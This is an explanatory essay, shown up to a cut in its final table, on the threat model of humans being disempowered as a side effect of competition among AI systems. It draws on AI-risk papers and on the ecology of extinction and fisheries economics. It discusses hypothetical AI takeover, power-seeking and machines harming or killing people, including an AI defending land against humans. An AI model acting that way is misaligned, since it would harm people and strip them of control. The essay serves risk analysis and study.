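# Human disempowerment through side effects of competition among AI systems

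## What the threat model says

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have described several ways in which people could lose control of their future. In one, AI systems compete with one another and grow, using up or spoiling what humans live on, although none of the systems is hostile to humans. The main evidence that this could happen comes from the fate of other species. The Xerces blue was a small butterfly that lived only on the coastal sand dunes of the San Francisco peninsula. As San Francisco grew, builders covered the dunes with streets and houses, destroying the plants that the caterpillars ate. The builders had nothing against the butterfly, and most of them had probably never heard of it. Naturalists last saw it in the early 1940s.

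The loss of the butterfly was a side effect, meaning a consequence that the actor neither seeks nor takes into account. Economists call a harmful side effect a negative externality. The butterfly was a bystander, which here means a species, including humanity, harmed by an activity not aimed at it. In the proposed parallel, AI systems are the builders and humans are the butterfly. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat to us*, machine-learning researcher David Krueger said that people reshaped the Earth and many species died out, and that if AI came to reshape it more than people have, humans might find the result very difficult or impossible to live in.

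### The five steps

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares threat modeling to NASA's study of how a space mission could go badly wrong. The analyst looks for failures plausible enough to deserve attention and does not have to show that any will happen. The threat model of side effects has five steps.

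1. Several AI systems compete. The world is multipolar, meaning that it has several powerful AI systems or groups, none of which controls the rest.
2. Competition rewards expansion, which is growth in the energy, land, materials and machines that AI systems use.
3. Expansion changes the environment and takes resources.
4. Humans lose what they live on: the minimum of food, energy, land and clean air and water that they need.
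5. Humans can no longer reverse the change.

Bales uses "multipolar" more narrowly, to mean a world where humans and human institutions hold the power and no single actor can defy all the others. The chain could start in that world, but it ends in one where AI systems hold much of the power.

Only the beginning of the chain is visible today. Populations of autonomous AI devices already compete for finite shared resources, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). In the setting it examines, each AI agent repeatedly decides whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing the resource's capacity or the number of other agents. When the resource was scarce, variety among the AI models and reinforcement learning (training by reward) both increased dangerous overloads, while factions among the agents made overloads less likely. This competition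 is over access to things that people own and can switch off, which is a long way from competition over farmland or sunlight.

Expansion of data centres and their power supply is also under way, but companies and governments decide on it, not AI systems. The idea that AI systems would come to drive expansion themselves is conjecture. The last two steps are also conjecture, since the growth of AI has not yet deprived any country of its food or water, and people can still stop it.

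Two mathematical models from November 2026 bear on these later steps, and the first partly contradicts the chain. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), competition among AI systems raises the share of resources that goes to humans, because it determines how much the systems give in return for whatever humans supply. That holds only while the AI systems depend on humans. Once the dependence ends, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, however many AI systems there are. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives a bleaker result from growth alone. As AI systems multiply, the human effort that keeps them aligned with people is spread over more copies, until alignment disappears. If AI can also outgrow humans without that effort, the human population falls towards zero. Neither model establishes whether its assumptions will hold. But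 the first suggests that competition among AI systems is dangerous to humans mainly when those systems no longer depend on human labour, a condition that the five steps leave unstated.

Each step the chain requires also makes the whole less likely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For illustration, someone who gave each of the five steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would have to give the whole chain about 8%. Good evidence that AI systems compete therefore does little by itself to show that humans will go hungry.

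### Disempowerment, extinction and intent

The chain ends in disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from extinction, which they define as the disappearance of every living human. On their account, even a large and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered if people had lost both their influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither heavy dependence on machines nor a temporary loss of control is enough.

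Extinction is harder to argue for, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some of them would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive. The loss of food, land and clean water in the fourth step might kill everyone, or it might leave a smaller and poorer humanity with no say in what happens next. The threat model includes both outcomes.

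Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that many AI systems can exclude humans from power as thoroughly as one can, even if the systems hold each other in check. The paper compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world. Humans have fought, outbid and restrained one another throughout their history without this giving chimpanzees any say in what happens to their forests.

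Carlsmith calls the wider argument from chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence does not bring control by itself. Human control over other species is also limited. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape much of how they build AI systems and what powers they give them. This last difference seems to me to weaken the comparison most, though how much depends on whether the builders can act together, which competition makes harder.

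Carlsmith's own threat model is instead deliberate takeover by AI systems that make plans, understand their situation, and seek power over humans because power helps with almost any objective. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5%, and in 2022 raised the figure to more than 10%. Neither estimate applies to the side-effects model, which does not require any system to seek power over people. Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not *try* to spread. Harm from side effects is closer to the contamination, except that its source keeps growing. The two models can overlap, though. An AI system that defends its solar farm against people who want the land back has begun, in a small way, to seek power over them.

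Misuse by people is easier to distinguish from this threat. Bales, drawing on a taxonomy by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, separates misuse, accidents and systemic harms. Misuse involves a malicious person, such as a terrorist who gets help from AI with a biological weapon. An accident comes from a flawed system, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Systemic harm emerges from the actions of many agents and has no single culprit or decisive event. The side effects of competition among AI systems are systemic harms.

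Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort catastrophes by intent. They consider only events in which all or almost all humans are killed, which excludes falling birth rates and the disempowerment of people who remain alive. If there was an intent to kill, they classify the event by whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself had that intent. Otherwise, they classify the deaths as unintentional, and the example they give is a story of industrial progress.

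In the story, robots take over nearly all work, and many gain legal rights. They become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of voters. In more and more regions, farming earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines increases in some places. People protest, but they no longer have any economic or political power. Agriculture is abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

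The machines in this story kill violent protesters on purpose, treating them as pests. The case still counts as unintentional because those killings are not what ends humanity. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about intentional killing by AI, the machines eventually harvest living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The difference between taking the land that feeds people and taking the people themselves is clear enough for classification, though it would matter less to the victims.

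Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer the question "But how?" and do not present them as inevitable. The most doubtful part of the unintentional story is arguably political. Governments already protect farmland from more profitable uses, and in the story they stop only because robot voters have come to outnumber human voters. Competition among AI systems is only part of the story's background.

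### Where the idea comes from

The idea dates back to at least 2000, when *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000) quoted a passage from *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec imagined robot industries competing with each other for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. The harm to humans is a by-product of the industries bidding against each other. Moravec gave the marsupials of South America as a precedent. By his account, most of them disappeared within a few thousand years of the arrival of slightly more efficient mammals from the north. He also thought governments could hold the process off, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries and using the proceeds to support people in comfort.

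This kind of competition need not be violent. A profile of Moravec on Elon University's website describes machines that a bankrupt company has left unsupervised in space. They turn all the local material into more machines and use all the available sunlight, leaving nothing for anyone else. Yet they rarely fight, because fighting wastes energy and a third machine can consume the pieces.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), comes closest to covering the whole chain. It describes a scenario in which autonomous corporations, companies that run without people, outcompete and replace human institutions. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and supply the others with raw materials. If together they can sustain and expand an economy without humans, humanity has nothing left to trade and loses its influence over them. Their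 resource use and waste would then be hazardous to humans, unless the leading corporations coordinated to protect people for reasons other than humans' economic output.

Critch and Krueger justify the words "by default" with what they call the human fragility argument. They define AI technology as *prepotent* if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, agriculture and industry included, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone agreed to try. Humans can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, water, food and exposure to poisons, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would therefore not support human life, and an unstoppable transformation that nobody had tried to make safe would probably produce one of them.

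Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to an uninhabitable Earth is unlikely, but they argue that there are many routes and one is enough. Suppose, again only for illustration, that human life depended on ten conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one failed would be about 40%. It would be lower if the same expansion threatened all ten, because the conditions would then tend to fail or hold together.

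The argument is weakest in its step from "most possible states" to "probably". Critch and Krueger liken an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to humans. But people don't pick AI systems at random. They build them for use on this planet, under its laws and for human customers, and the resulting systems may have little reason to change the air or the temperature. Critch and Krueger recognise that the risk depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which depends in turn on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. Their argument shows convincingly that humans could survive in only a few of the possible states. How likely people are to reach one of those states is a separate question, and competition enters the argument there, as a reason to expect less care.

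Critch returned to the subject in 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single human or machine causing it. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone outside their network. A company in that network could be serving its human shareholders faithfully, and it is not obvious when it would start to use its resources against their interests.

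*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with extinct species most directly. It responds to the hope that humans and AI systems might strike a mutually beneficial bargain. Bengio and colleagues observe that such bargains exist in nature, and that even a predator needs its prey to survive, but that many species had no such protection and died out. They think invasive species are a better analogy, because developers design AI systems to do what humans do and so to occupy the human niche. They add that human activities are unintentionally causing a mass extinction now, and they call the same fate a real possibility for humans if people build superintelligent agents. The passage is short, and most of the surrounding argument concerns AI systems that deliberately act against humans to avoid being switched off. It shows that a far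 more powerful party can destroy others without meaning to, but gives no estimate of how often that happens.

None of these texts sets out all five steps in order. Moravec describes the competition among machines and the rising prices, Critch and Krueger describe the self-sufficient economy and the physical danger, and Bengio and colleagues discuss the record of other species. Critch and Krueger also reverse the end of the chain, as does the story about farmland, so that humans lose their influence before they suffer physical harm. The order matters because shrinking harvests are a useful warning only while people still control governments and power stations and can respond.

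## How people have driven species extinct without meaning to

The idea that a powerful species can destroy others as a side effect is based on extinctions that biologists have studied closely, though they disagree about much of the record. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) tracks how close species are to dying out in its Red List, which includes nearly a thousand extinctions since 1500. Of the five causes biologists usually identify, only direct killing is aimed at the species that suffers. The others are conversion of habitat to other uses, climate change, pollution and introduced species.

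The causes of completed extinctions differ from the causes of present decline. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of causes for recent decades. It screened more than 45,000 studies and used the 163 that compared the damage done by at least two of five causes. It compared the causes in pairs and ranked highest those that most often did more damage than the other cause in the pair. Habitat conversion came first, followed by direct killing and harvesting, pollution, climate change and introduced species. The method doesn't estimate each cause's share of the damage, and in nearly 30% of the paired comparisons the lower-ranked cause did more damage.

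### How dominant people are

A dominant species takes a large share of the resources in its environment and changes that environment for other species. One measure of human dominance is the human share of plant growth, which ecologists call the human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the carbon that plants turn into leaves, wood and roots in a year, minus what they burn for energy. The human share includes crops, timber and grazed grass, and also growth lost where a road or a poor field has replaced more productive vegetation.

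Krausmann and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated that the share of potential plant growth on land appropriated by people rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The human population roughly quadrupled in that time, so use per person fell. They expected the share to reach only 27–29% by 2050, but as much as 44% if the world grew crops for energy on a large scale.

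*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) put people at about 390 million tonnes, livestock at 630 million and wild mammals at 60 million. Two-thirds of the wild mammal mass is whales, seals and other marine mammals, so the wild share on land is about 2%. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in 1850 wild mammals weighed about as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. The total mass of wild mammals has more than halved since then.

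Yet most wild mammal species still exist. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts about 5,700 living species and 80 known from historical reports to have died out since 1500. Most of the surviving species now live in smaller numbers on land whose use people decide, which resembles disempowerment more than extinction.

### Habitat conversion

People clear land mainly to farm it. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses the state of nature for governments. Its *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report* (Díaz, Settele and colleagues, 2019) reported that people use over a third of the world's land surface for crops or livestock and have significantly altered 75% of the total. Farms, towns and roads have spread mostly into forests, wetlands and grasslands. In species-rich parts of the tropics,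 32 million hectares of old or recovering forest disappeared between 2010 and 2015, an area about the size of Poland.

Clearing land kills some animals and plants outright. Others lose their food or breeding sites, and the survivors may be so few and scattered that a drought or an outbreak of disease kills them off. Damming rivers also destroys habitat. During the twentieth century, power companies dammed the Coosa River in Alabama to generate electricity. The dams turned fast, shallow water into deep, slow water, and more than two dozen species of snail that lived on the river's shoals died out. The companies had nothing to gain from the snails' survival or their extinction.

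Habitat loss is the main cause of past extinctions on continents, where three-quarters of extinctions have been in rivers and lakes, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). It accounts for a smaller share of extinctions worldwide because most recorded extinctions happened on islands. It ranks first among the causes of recent declines on land and in fresh water.

### Direct killing

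Hunters, fishers and loggers kill animals and trees deliberately, but they rarely want the species to disappear. Sailors and fur traders in the Bering Sea killed Steller's sea cow for its meat and fat, and it was extinct by about 1768, less than thirty years after a European naturalist first described it. Turner (2026), in *The Biodiversity Bottleneck*, gives the passenger pigeon as an example of a bird lost to hunting for food. North American hunters sold pigeons to city markets in enormous numbers, even though those who lived off the birds had good reason to want more of them the following year. The last passenger pigeon died in a zoo in 1914.

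*Managing Natural Extinctions* (2025) describes most human-caused extinctions as unintended by-products, but makes exceptions for predators of livestock and germs that cause human disease. For example, the Tasmanian government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, striped marsupial carnivores that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and health workers deliberately eradicated smallpox.

Mongabay's account of extinctions since 1500 gives direct killing a smaller role than introduced species or habitat loss. Direct killing probably matters much more over a longer period, at least for mammals. At least 351 mammal species have died out in the last 126,000 years, most of them long before 1500. Researchers still disagree about how much people or a changing climate contributed to the loss of the largest ones, but *Managing Natural Extinctions* notes that recent analyses point to people as the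 likely main cause. Prehistoric people had no ploughs or cargo ships, so hunting was one of the few ways they could have caused these extinctions.

Direct killing is also a major cause of the present decline. Jaureguiberry and colleagues ranked it first among causes at sea and second overall, though the overall difference between it and habitat conversion was not statistically significant. Some of the animals killed at sea are caught by people fishing for something else, and those deaths do fit the bystander pattern.

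### Climate change

People burn coal, oil and gas for heat, transport and electricity, which warms the climate as a side effect. The Bramble Cay melomys, a small rodent, lived on a single low island on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Rising seas and storm surges repeatedly flooded the island and killed most of its plants, and nobody has seen the animal since 2009.

Few extinctions have so far been linked to climate change. In *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed 912 plant and animal extinctions from the past 500 years. They found no evidence that climate change had caused increasing numbers of extinctions over the last 200 years, according to the University of Arizona's account by Stolte (2025), *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. Mongabay's account of the same paper also mentions the lack of a clear signal, but then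 describes a significant rise in climate-linked losses.

Climate change also ranks well below the two leading causes of recent decline. It ranks first among the causes of change in which species live together in a place, but last among the causes of falling numbers in particular species. In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, Wiens said that climate change could still eliminate 30% or 40% of all species in the next hundred years.

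### Pollution

In the 1990s, farmers and vets in South Asia began giving cattle diclofenac, a cheap painkiller. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated cattle died of kidney failure. Within about fifteen years, India's population of white-rumped vultures, once among the most common large birds of prey in the world, had fallen by more than 99%. Nobody had considered the vultures when choosing the drug. Several governments later banned it for livestock, and the species survives.

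The case is typical in that pollution more often reduces a species' numbers than wipes it out. Pollution plays a minor part in Saban and Wiens's record of extinctions. Its rank among present causes is uncertain, because Jaureguiberry and colleagues put pollution third and climate change fourth, while Díaz and colleagues had them the other way round. Both rankings draw on the review of studies done for IPBES, so they probably differ mainly because the two causes are close in importance.

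### Introduced species

Introduced species have played a larger part in recorded extinctions than their low rank among the causes of the present decline suggests. A second IPBES assessment, *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), found that introduced species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. Of the extinctions due mainly to introduced species, 90% happened on islands. *The threat of invasive species to IUCN-listed critically endangered species* (Dueñas, Hemming and colleagues, 2021) found that introduced species threaten about 14% of the species now close to extinction. That share is much smaller, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

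People have moved many of these species on purpose, for food, hunting, ornament or pest control. Others travelled unnoticed in cargo. The brown tree snake probably reached Guam in military shipments around the end of the Second World War, and it then eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. On Pacific islands, officials released the rosy wolfsnail to eat another introduced snail that was damaging crops. It also ate the native tree snails, which the officials had not intended, and many of those species died out.

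In both cases the introduced species ate the native ones, but introduced species can also do harm in other ways. IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands* attributes 27% of documented harm to native species to changes in the ecosystem, 24% to competition, 18% to predation and 12% to plant-eating.

### Harm through a third species

A newcomer can also destroy a native species without eating it or crowding it out, if the two share a predator. As the newcomer becomes more common, it feeds more predators, which then eat more of the native species. The ecologist Robert Holt described this effect in *Predation, apparent competition, and the structure of prey communities* (1977). He called it apparent competition, because someone counting only the prey would see one species rise as the other fell and might conclude that they were competing for food.

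People nearly wiped out the foxes of California's Channel Islands by introducing pigs. Ranchers brought the pigs to some of the islands in the nineteenth century, and the pigs went wild. In the 1990s golden eagles from the mainland began to breed there, living largely on piglets. They also ate island foxes, which are about the size of a house cat and had not previously faced predators from the air. Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp (2002), in *Golden eagles, feral pigs, and insular carnivores*, traced the foxes' collapse to the eagles. On San Miguel, which had no pigs, eagles from neighbouring islands helped reduce the fox population from about 450 to 15 in roughly five years.

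The arithmetic is simple. Let *F* be the number of foxes, *r* the rate at which they would multiply without eagles, *a* the share of foxes that one eagle kills in a year, and *P* the number of eagles. The fox population then changes at the rate

*dF/dt* = *F*(*r* − *aP*),

and it shrinks whenever *P* is greater than *r/a*. If foxes could grow by 30% a year and each eagle took 2% of them, the limit would be 15 eagles. Were foxes the eagles' only food, the eagles would starve or leave as foxes became scarce, and the foxes could recover. But pigs keep the eagles fed. If there are enough pigs for 20 eagles, the number of eagles stays above 15 however few foxes remain, and the foxes head for zero.

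Pollution may also have contributed. The insecticide DDT had earlier wiped out the islands' bald eagles, which eat mostly fish and may have kept golden eagles away. A rancher's choice of livestock and a chemical company's waste may therefore have combined, decades later, to threaten an animal that neither had considered. Killing the pigs alone could have made matters worse, because hungry golden eagles would have turned to the last foxes. Conservationists therefore removed the pigs and relocated the golden eagles, and the foxes recovered.

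The foxes are relevant to the threat model because they show that a bystander can be in danger even when the dominant species takes nothing the bystander needs. Such harm would also be hard to foresee, since someone who checked only whether pigs were eating the foxes' food would have found little wrong.

### How much of the record fits the bystander pattern

The Red List gives the causes of extinctions but not people's intentions, so any estimate of the share they caused unintentionally is rough. One way to set a limit on the share caused by direct killing is to look at which species died out. According to *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025), snails and their relatives make up 28% of extinct species, vascular plants 17%, birds 17%, ray-finned fishes 10% and mammals 9%.

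Hunting falls mostly on birds and mammals, which make up only 26% of recorded extinctions since 1500. Hunting was surely not the main cause of all of these, since rats and cats destroyed many island birds, but people also overharvested some of the fish, plants and reptiles that went extinct. A fair guess is that 70–90% of all recorded extinctions since 1500 had mainly a bystander cause.

This guess is very rough because many extinctions had several causes, and hunters often killed the animals that had survived rats and farming. The share also varies by period and place. It would be lower if the count included the large mammals of the Ice Age, and lower for present declines at sea.

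Ignorance also explains less of the damage than it once did. Roy and colleagues write that people introduced many species without considering or knowing the harm those species would do. But someone who clears tropical forest today may know that rare species live in it and clear it anyway, even though they aren't trying to kill them. A full account therefore has to include people who knew about the harm and gave it too little weight.

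### Habitat loss and delayed extinction

Habitat conversion leads the present decline but not the list of past extinctions, and part of the reason may be delay. Ecologists have long estimated the eventual losses from the species-area relation,

*S* = *cA*<sup>*z*</sup>,

where *S* is the number of species in an area *A*, *c* is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism, and *z* says how quickly the number of species rises with area. A common value for *z* is 0.25. When habitat shrinks, *c* cancels out, and the share of species that remains is the share of habitat that remains, raised to the power *z*. Losing 90% of a forest leaves 0.1<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 56% of its species. The other 44% eventually disappear.

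| Habitat lost | Species lost if *z* = 0.15 | Species lost if *z* = 0.25 | Species lost if *z* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

With *z* at 0.25, clearing the first half of a forest eliminates only 16% of its species, and clearing the last fragments causes most of the loss. These figures are sensitive to *z*, which varies from place to place.

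The relation does not give a date. Species can linger for decades or centuries in habitat too small to support them for good, and ecologists call these future losses the extinction debt. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) worked out the idea in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*. Their model divides a landscape into many sites. A species spreads from occupied sites to empty ones at a rate *k* and dies out on occupied sites at a rate *m*. If people destroy a share *D* of the sites, the share *p* that the species occupies changes at the rate

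*dp/dt* = *kp*(1 − *D* − *p*) − *mp*.

This settles at *p* = 1 − *D* − *m/k*. The species filled 1 − *m/k* of the sites before any destruction, so it dies out once the destroyed share reaches the share it used to fill. A species that had occupied 20% of the sites would die out after 20% of all sites were destroyed, even though 80% of the landscape was intact, because its offspring would too rarely land on a usable site. There would be no sudden change on the day the last of that 20% was destroyed.

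That equation applies to the strongest competitor in the model, which the other species do not affect. Tilman and colleagues assumed that strong competitors spread poorly, and so found that the best competitors could be among the first to go extinct. That order does not hold where the assumption is false. The delay before extinction is a more general result, and it matters for the last step of the threat model, in which people can no longer reverse the damage. A population can still look healthy after it has passed the point where it would survive unaided.

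*Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (He and Hubbell, 2011) argues that the usual calculation, which runs the species–area curve backwards, predicts too many extinctions. An ecologist building the curve adds a species on meeting its first individual, but to make a species extinct, people have to destroy the habitat of its last individual, which normally takes a larger area. The overestimate was as much as 160% in the paper's data. At that extreme, the 44% in the example would fall to about 17%.

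Their geometry is sound for species that vanish as soon as their habitat does, but it leaves out species that die out later. Rybicki and Hanski (2013) simulated both immediate and delayed extinctions in *Species–area relationships and extinctions caused by habitat loss and fragmentation*. The alternative curve, which counts only species confined to the destroyed area, missed the delayed extinctions. Where the remaining habitat was in many small pieces, even the traditional relation could predict too few extinctions. The 44% is therefore best read as a rough long-term estimate that could be too high or too low.

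Díaz and colleagues estimate that about 1 million species face extinction. In the groups of animals and plants that experts have assessed, about 25% of species are threatened on average, and the researchers applied that proportion to species nobody has assessed. They expect many of these extinctions within decades unless people reduce the pressure on these species.

### Whether extinctions are speeding up

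Saban and Wiens found that extinctions of plants, arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a hundred years ago. If habitat loss were already causing extinctions at the rate many people fear, the recorded number should be rising. Nearly two-thirds of the species lost since 1500 lived only on islands, and they died out mainly because of introduced species. Most threatened species today live on mainlands and are losing habitat. Wiens told Stolte that this difference makes it a mistake to project past extinctions into the future.

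The slowdown in recent decades was statistically significant only for arthropods and plants, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the blog Climate Science (2026). For all species together, and for birds and mammals separately, the trend was downward but not significant. These results are good evidence against rapid acceleration but weaker evidence of a general decline.

Wiens and Saban found a similar pattern for genera, the groups of related species one level up. Of 22,760 genera with at least one species on the Red List, 102 (0.45%) have died out. Three-quarters of those lived only on islands, and the worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. Wiens and Saban offer three possible reasons for the slowdown since then. Conservation has saved some birds and mammals. The most vulnerable genera may already have died out, in which case losses slowed partly because fewer such genera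 were left. New extinctions may also be slow to appear on the Red List, although Wiens and Saban doubt that delays alone could explain a decline lasting over a century.

The list is also very incomplete, because many species vanish before anyone describes or checks on them. *Dark extinctions in a rapidly changing world* (Essl, Dullinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten sources of gaps and bias in the record of extinctions. Only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species have a Red List assessment. Wiens and Saban answer that extinct genera are just as rare in well-studied groups such as amphibians and lizards. They also found 32 insect genera whose only assessed species was extinct, which suggests that assessors look first at insects they already think are gone.

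Estimates of how many species have died out depend heavily on how researchers treat species that nobody has assessed. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022), in *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, estimated that 7.5–13% of all known species have died out since about 1500, while the Red List records 0.04% as extinct. They extrapolated from snails and other molluscs, which have suffered unusually heavy losses, so their figure may be too high. When Wiens and Saban questioned the idea of a sixth mass extinction in 2025, Cowie and colleagues objected that the pair had divided known extinctions by all known species, which treated every unassessed species as still alive. Wiens and Saban replied in a note titled *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

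By rough arithmetic, the estimated extinction rate depends heavily on this choice. Biologists measure extinction rates per million species per year, and *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives the natural rate as 0.1 to 1. Spread over 500 years and nearly 2 million known species, 912 extinctions come to about 0.9, which is within the natural range. The 989 extinct species on the Red List, divided among the 163,022 it has assessed, give about 12 over the same period. Cowie and colleagues' percentages imply 150 to 260. The lowest figure is certainly too low, because it counts species whose status is unknown as surviving. Díaz and colleagues put the current rate at at least tens to hundreds of times the average of the past 10 million years.

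Even at high extinction rates, a mass extinction, which biologists usually define as the loss of at least 75% of species, would take a long time. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* projects that it would take between about 2,600 and 35,000 years. But several hundred confirmed cases are enough to show that a dominant species can destroy others without meaning to, which is all the side-effects argument requires. The record gives little support to the idea that bystanders usually die out, since about 0.6% of assessed species are listed as extinct after five centuries of human expansion. That figure understates the danger if the extinction debt is large, but the size of the debt is unknown.

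Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, whose 2023 study described a rapidly accelerating loss of genera, told Science News that steep falls in the numbers of living things matter more than whether the last individual of a species has died. Ehrlich added that people are losing their ability to sustain civilization. Wiens and Saban think the loss of genera does not support that claim, because most of the lost genera lived on remote islands. But Ceballos and Ehrlich have a strong case about falling numbers. Díaz and colleagues estimate that native species in most major land habitats have become at least 20% less abundant on average, mostly since 1900, and nearly all of those species still survive.

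## What competition between people adds to the damage

Most of the species in the record died out because people had become numerous and well equipped. It is less clear whether rivalry between people contributed much, and the threat model depends on rivalry making a difference. If one powerful AI system would take as much land and energy as ten competing ones, competition would not explain the harm, and agreements among AI developers to limit competition would not help.

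There is a good case for blaming human dominance alone. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) traces human-caused extinctions to technological progress. Better technology makes hunting cheaper, raises incomes and so increases demand for luxuries such as shark-fin soup, and lets people farm land that was previously unprofitable. All of this can happen without competition between people. Soviet planners had no rival cotton growers to worry about, yet from the 1960s they irrigated cotton with water diverted from the rivers that fed the Aral Sea. The sea shrank and became saltier until most of its native fish had disappeared.

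Fisheries are the best place to look for a separate effect of competition, because economists have modelled competition there since the 1950s and governments have restrained it in some fisheries but not in others. Fishing also kills many animals that fishers are not trying to catch. According to *Evaluating the Potential Effectiveness of Compensatory Mitigation Strategies for Marine Bycatch*, this bycatch threatened 239 species of cetaceans, sharks, sea turtles and seabirds in 2008, while deliberate harvesting threatened 118.

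### Open access

Under open access, anyone may take from a shared resource and nobody can limit the total taken. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" made the problem famous. Many communities that share a pasture or a fishing ground keep outsiders away and limit what members take. Hardin's conclusion is therefore not a scientific law, though Feeny and colleagues (1990) note that some people treated it as one. What follows applies to resources that nobody manages this way.

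In 1954 the economist H. Scott Gordon worked out how a fleet behaves under open access, using a description of fish stocks by the biologist Milner Schaefer. FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out the combined model. Let *X* be the weight of fish in the sea, *K* the most that the sea can support, and *r* the rate at which a small stock grows. Let *E* be the fishing effort, which can be thought of as the number of boats, and *q* the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. The stock then changes at the rate

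*dX/dt* = *rX*(1 − *X/K*) − *qEX*.

If the number of boats holds steady, the stock settles at *X* = *K*(1 − *qE/r*). With a price *p* for fish and a yearly cost *c* for each boat, the fleet's profit is *pqEX* − *cE*.

Under open access, newcomers keep arriving as long as a boat earns more than it costs. They stop when the stock has fallen to *c*/(*pq*), and by then the number of boats is

*E* = (*r/q*)(1 − *c*/(*pqK*)).

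Someone who owned the whole fishery would choose the number of boats that maximized total profit. This is exactly half as many as there would be under open competition, provided the owner values next year's money as highly as this year's.

For example, let *r* = 0.4, *q* = 0.01, *K* = 1,000, *p* = 1 and *c* = 2. A single owner would then use 16 boats, each earning 6 and costing 2. A seventeenth boat would thin the stock slightly and reduce every boat's earnings to 5.75. The newcomer would make a profit of 3.75, but the other 16 boats would lose 4 between them. A single owner would count that loss and stop at 16, but under open access newcomers ignore it and keep joining until there are 32 boats and no profit. The fleet is then twice as large as the single owner's and catches a third less fish.

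The doubling follows from the equations, so finding it in a model of a real fishery is not evidence that it occurs. For example, *Multispecies fisheries management of the Sultanate of Oman using bioeconomic model* gives, for one species of mackerel, about 8,950 boats under open access and about 4,480 at maximum profit. The model assumes that prices and technology stay constant and that the stock responds immediately to fishing. FAO notes that effort in some fisheries could be more than twice the best level.

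### A species that nobody wants to catch

Suppose the boats also kill an animal that nobody buys. Like the Channel Islands foxes hunted by eagles, the animal dies out if the boats keep killing a larger share of it each year than it can replace. If its population can grow by 4% a year and each boat kills 0.2% of it a year, it can withstand up to 20 boats. It therefore survives the single owner's fleet, which is smaller than that, but dies out under open access, which brings more than 20 boats.

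| Who fishes | Boats | Fish stock | Yearly catch | Fleet's profit | Share of bystanders killed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 16 | 600 | 96 | 64 | 3.2% |
| Two rival owners | 21.3 | 467 | 99.6 | 56.9 | 4.3% |
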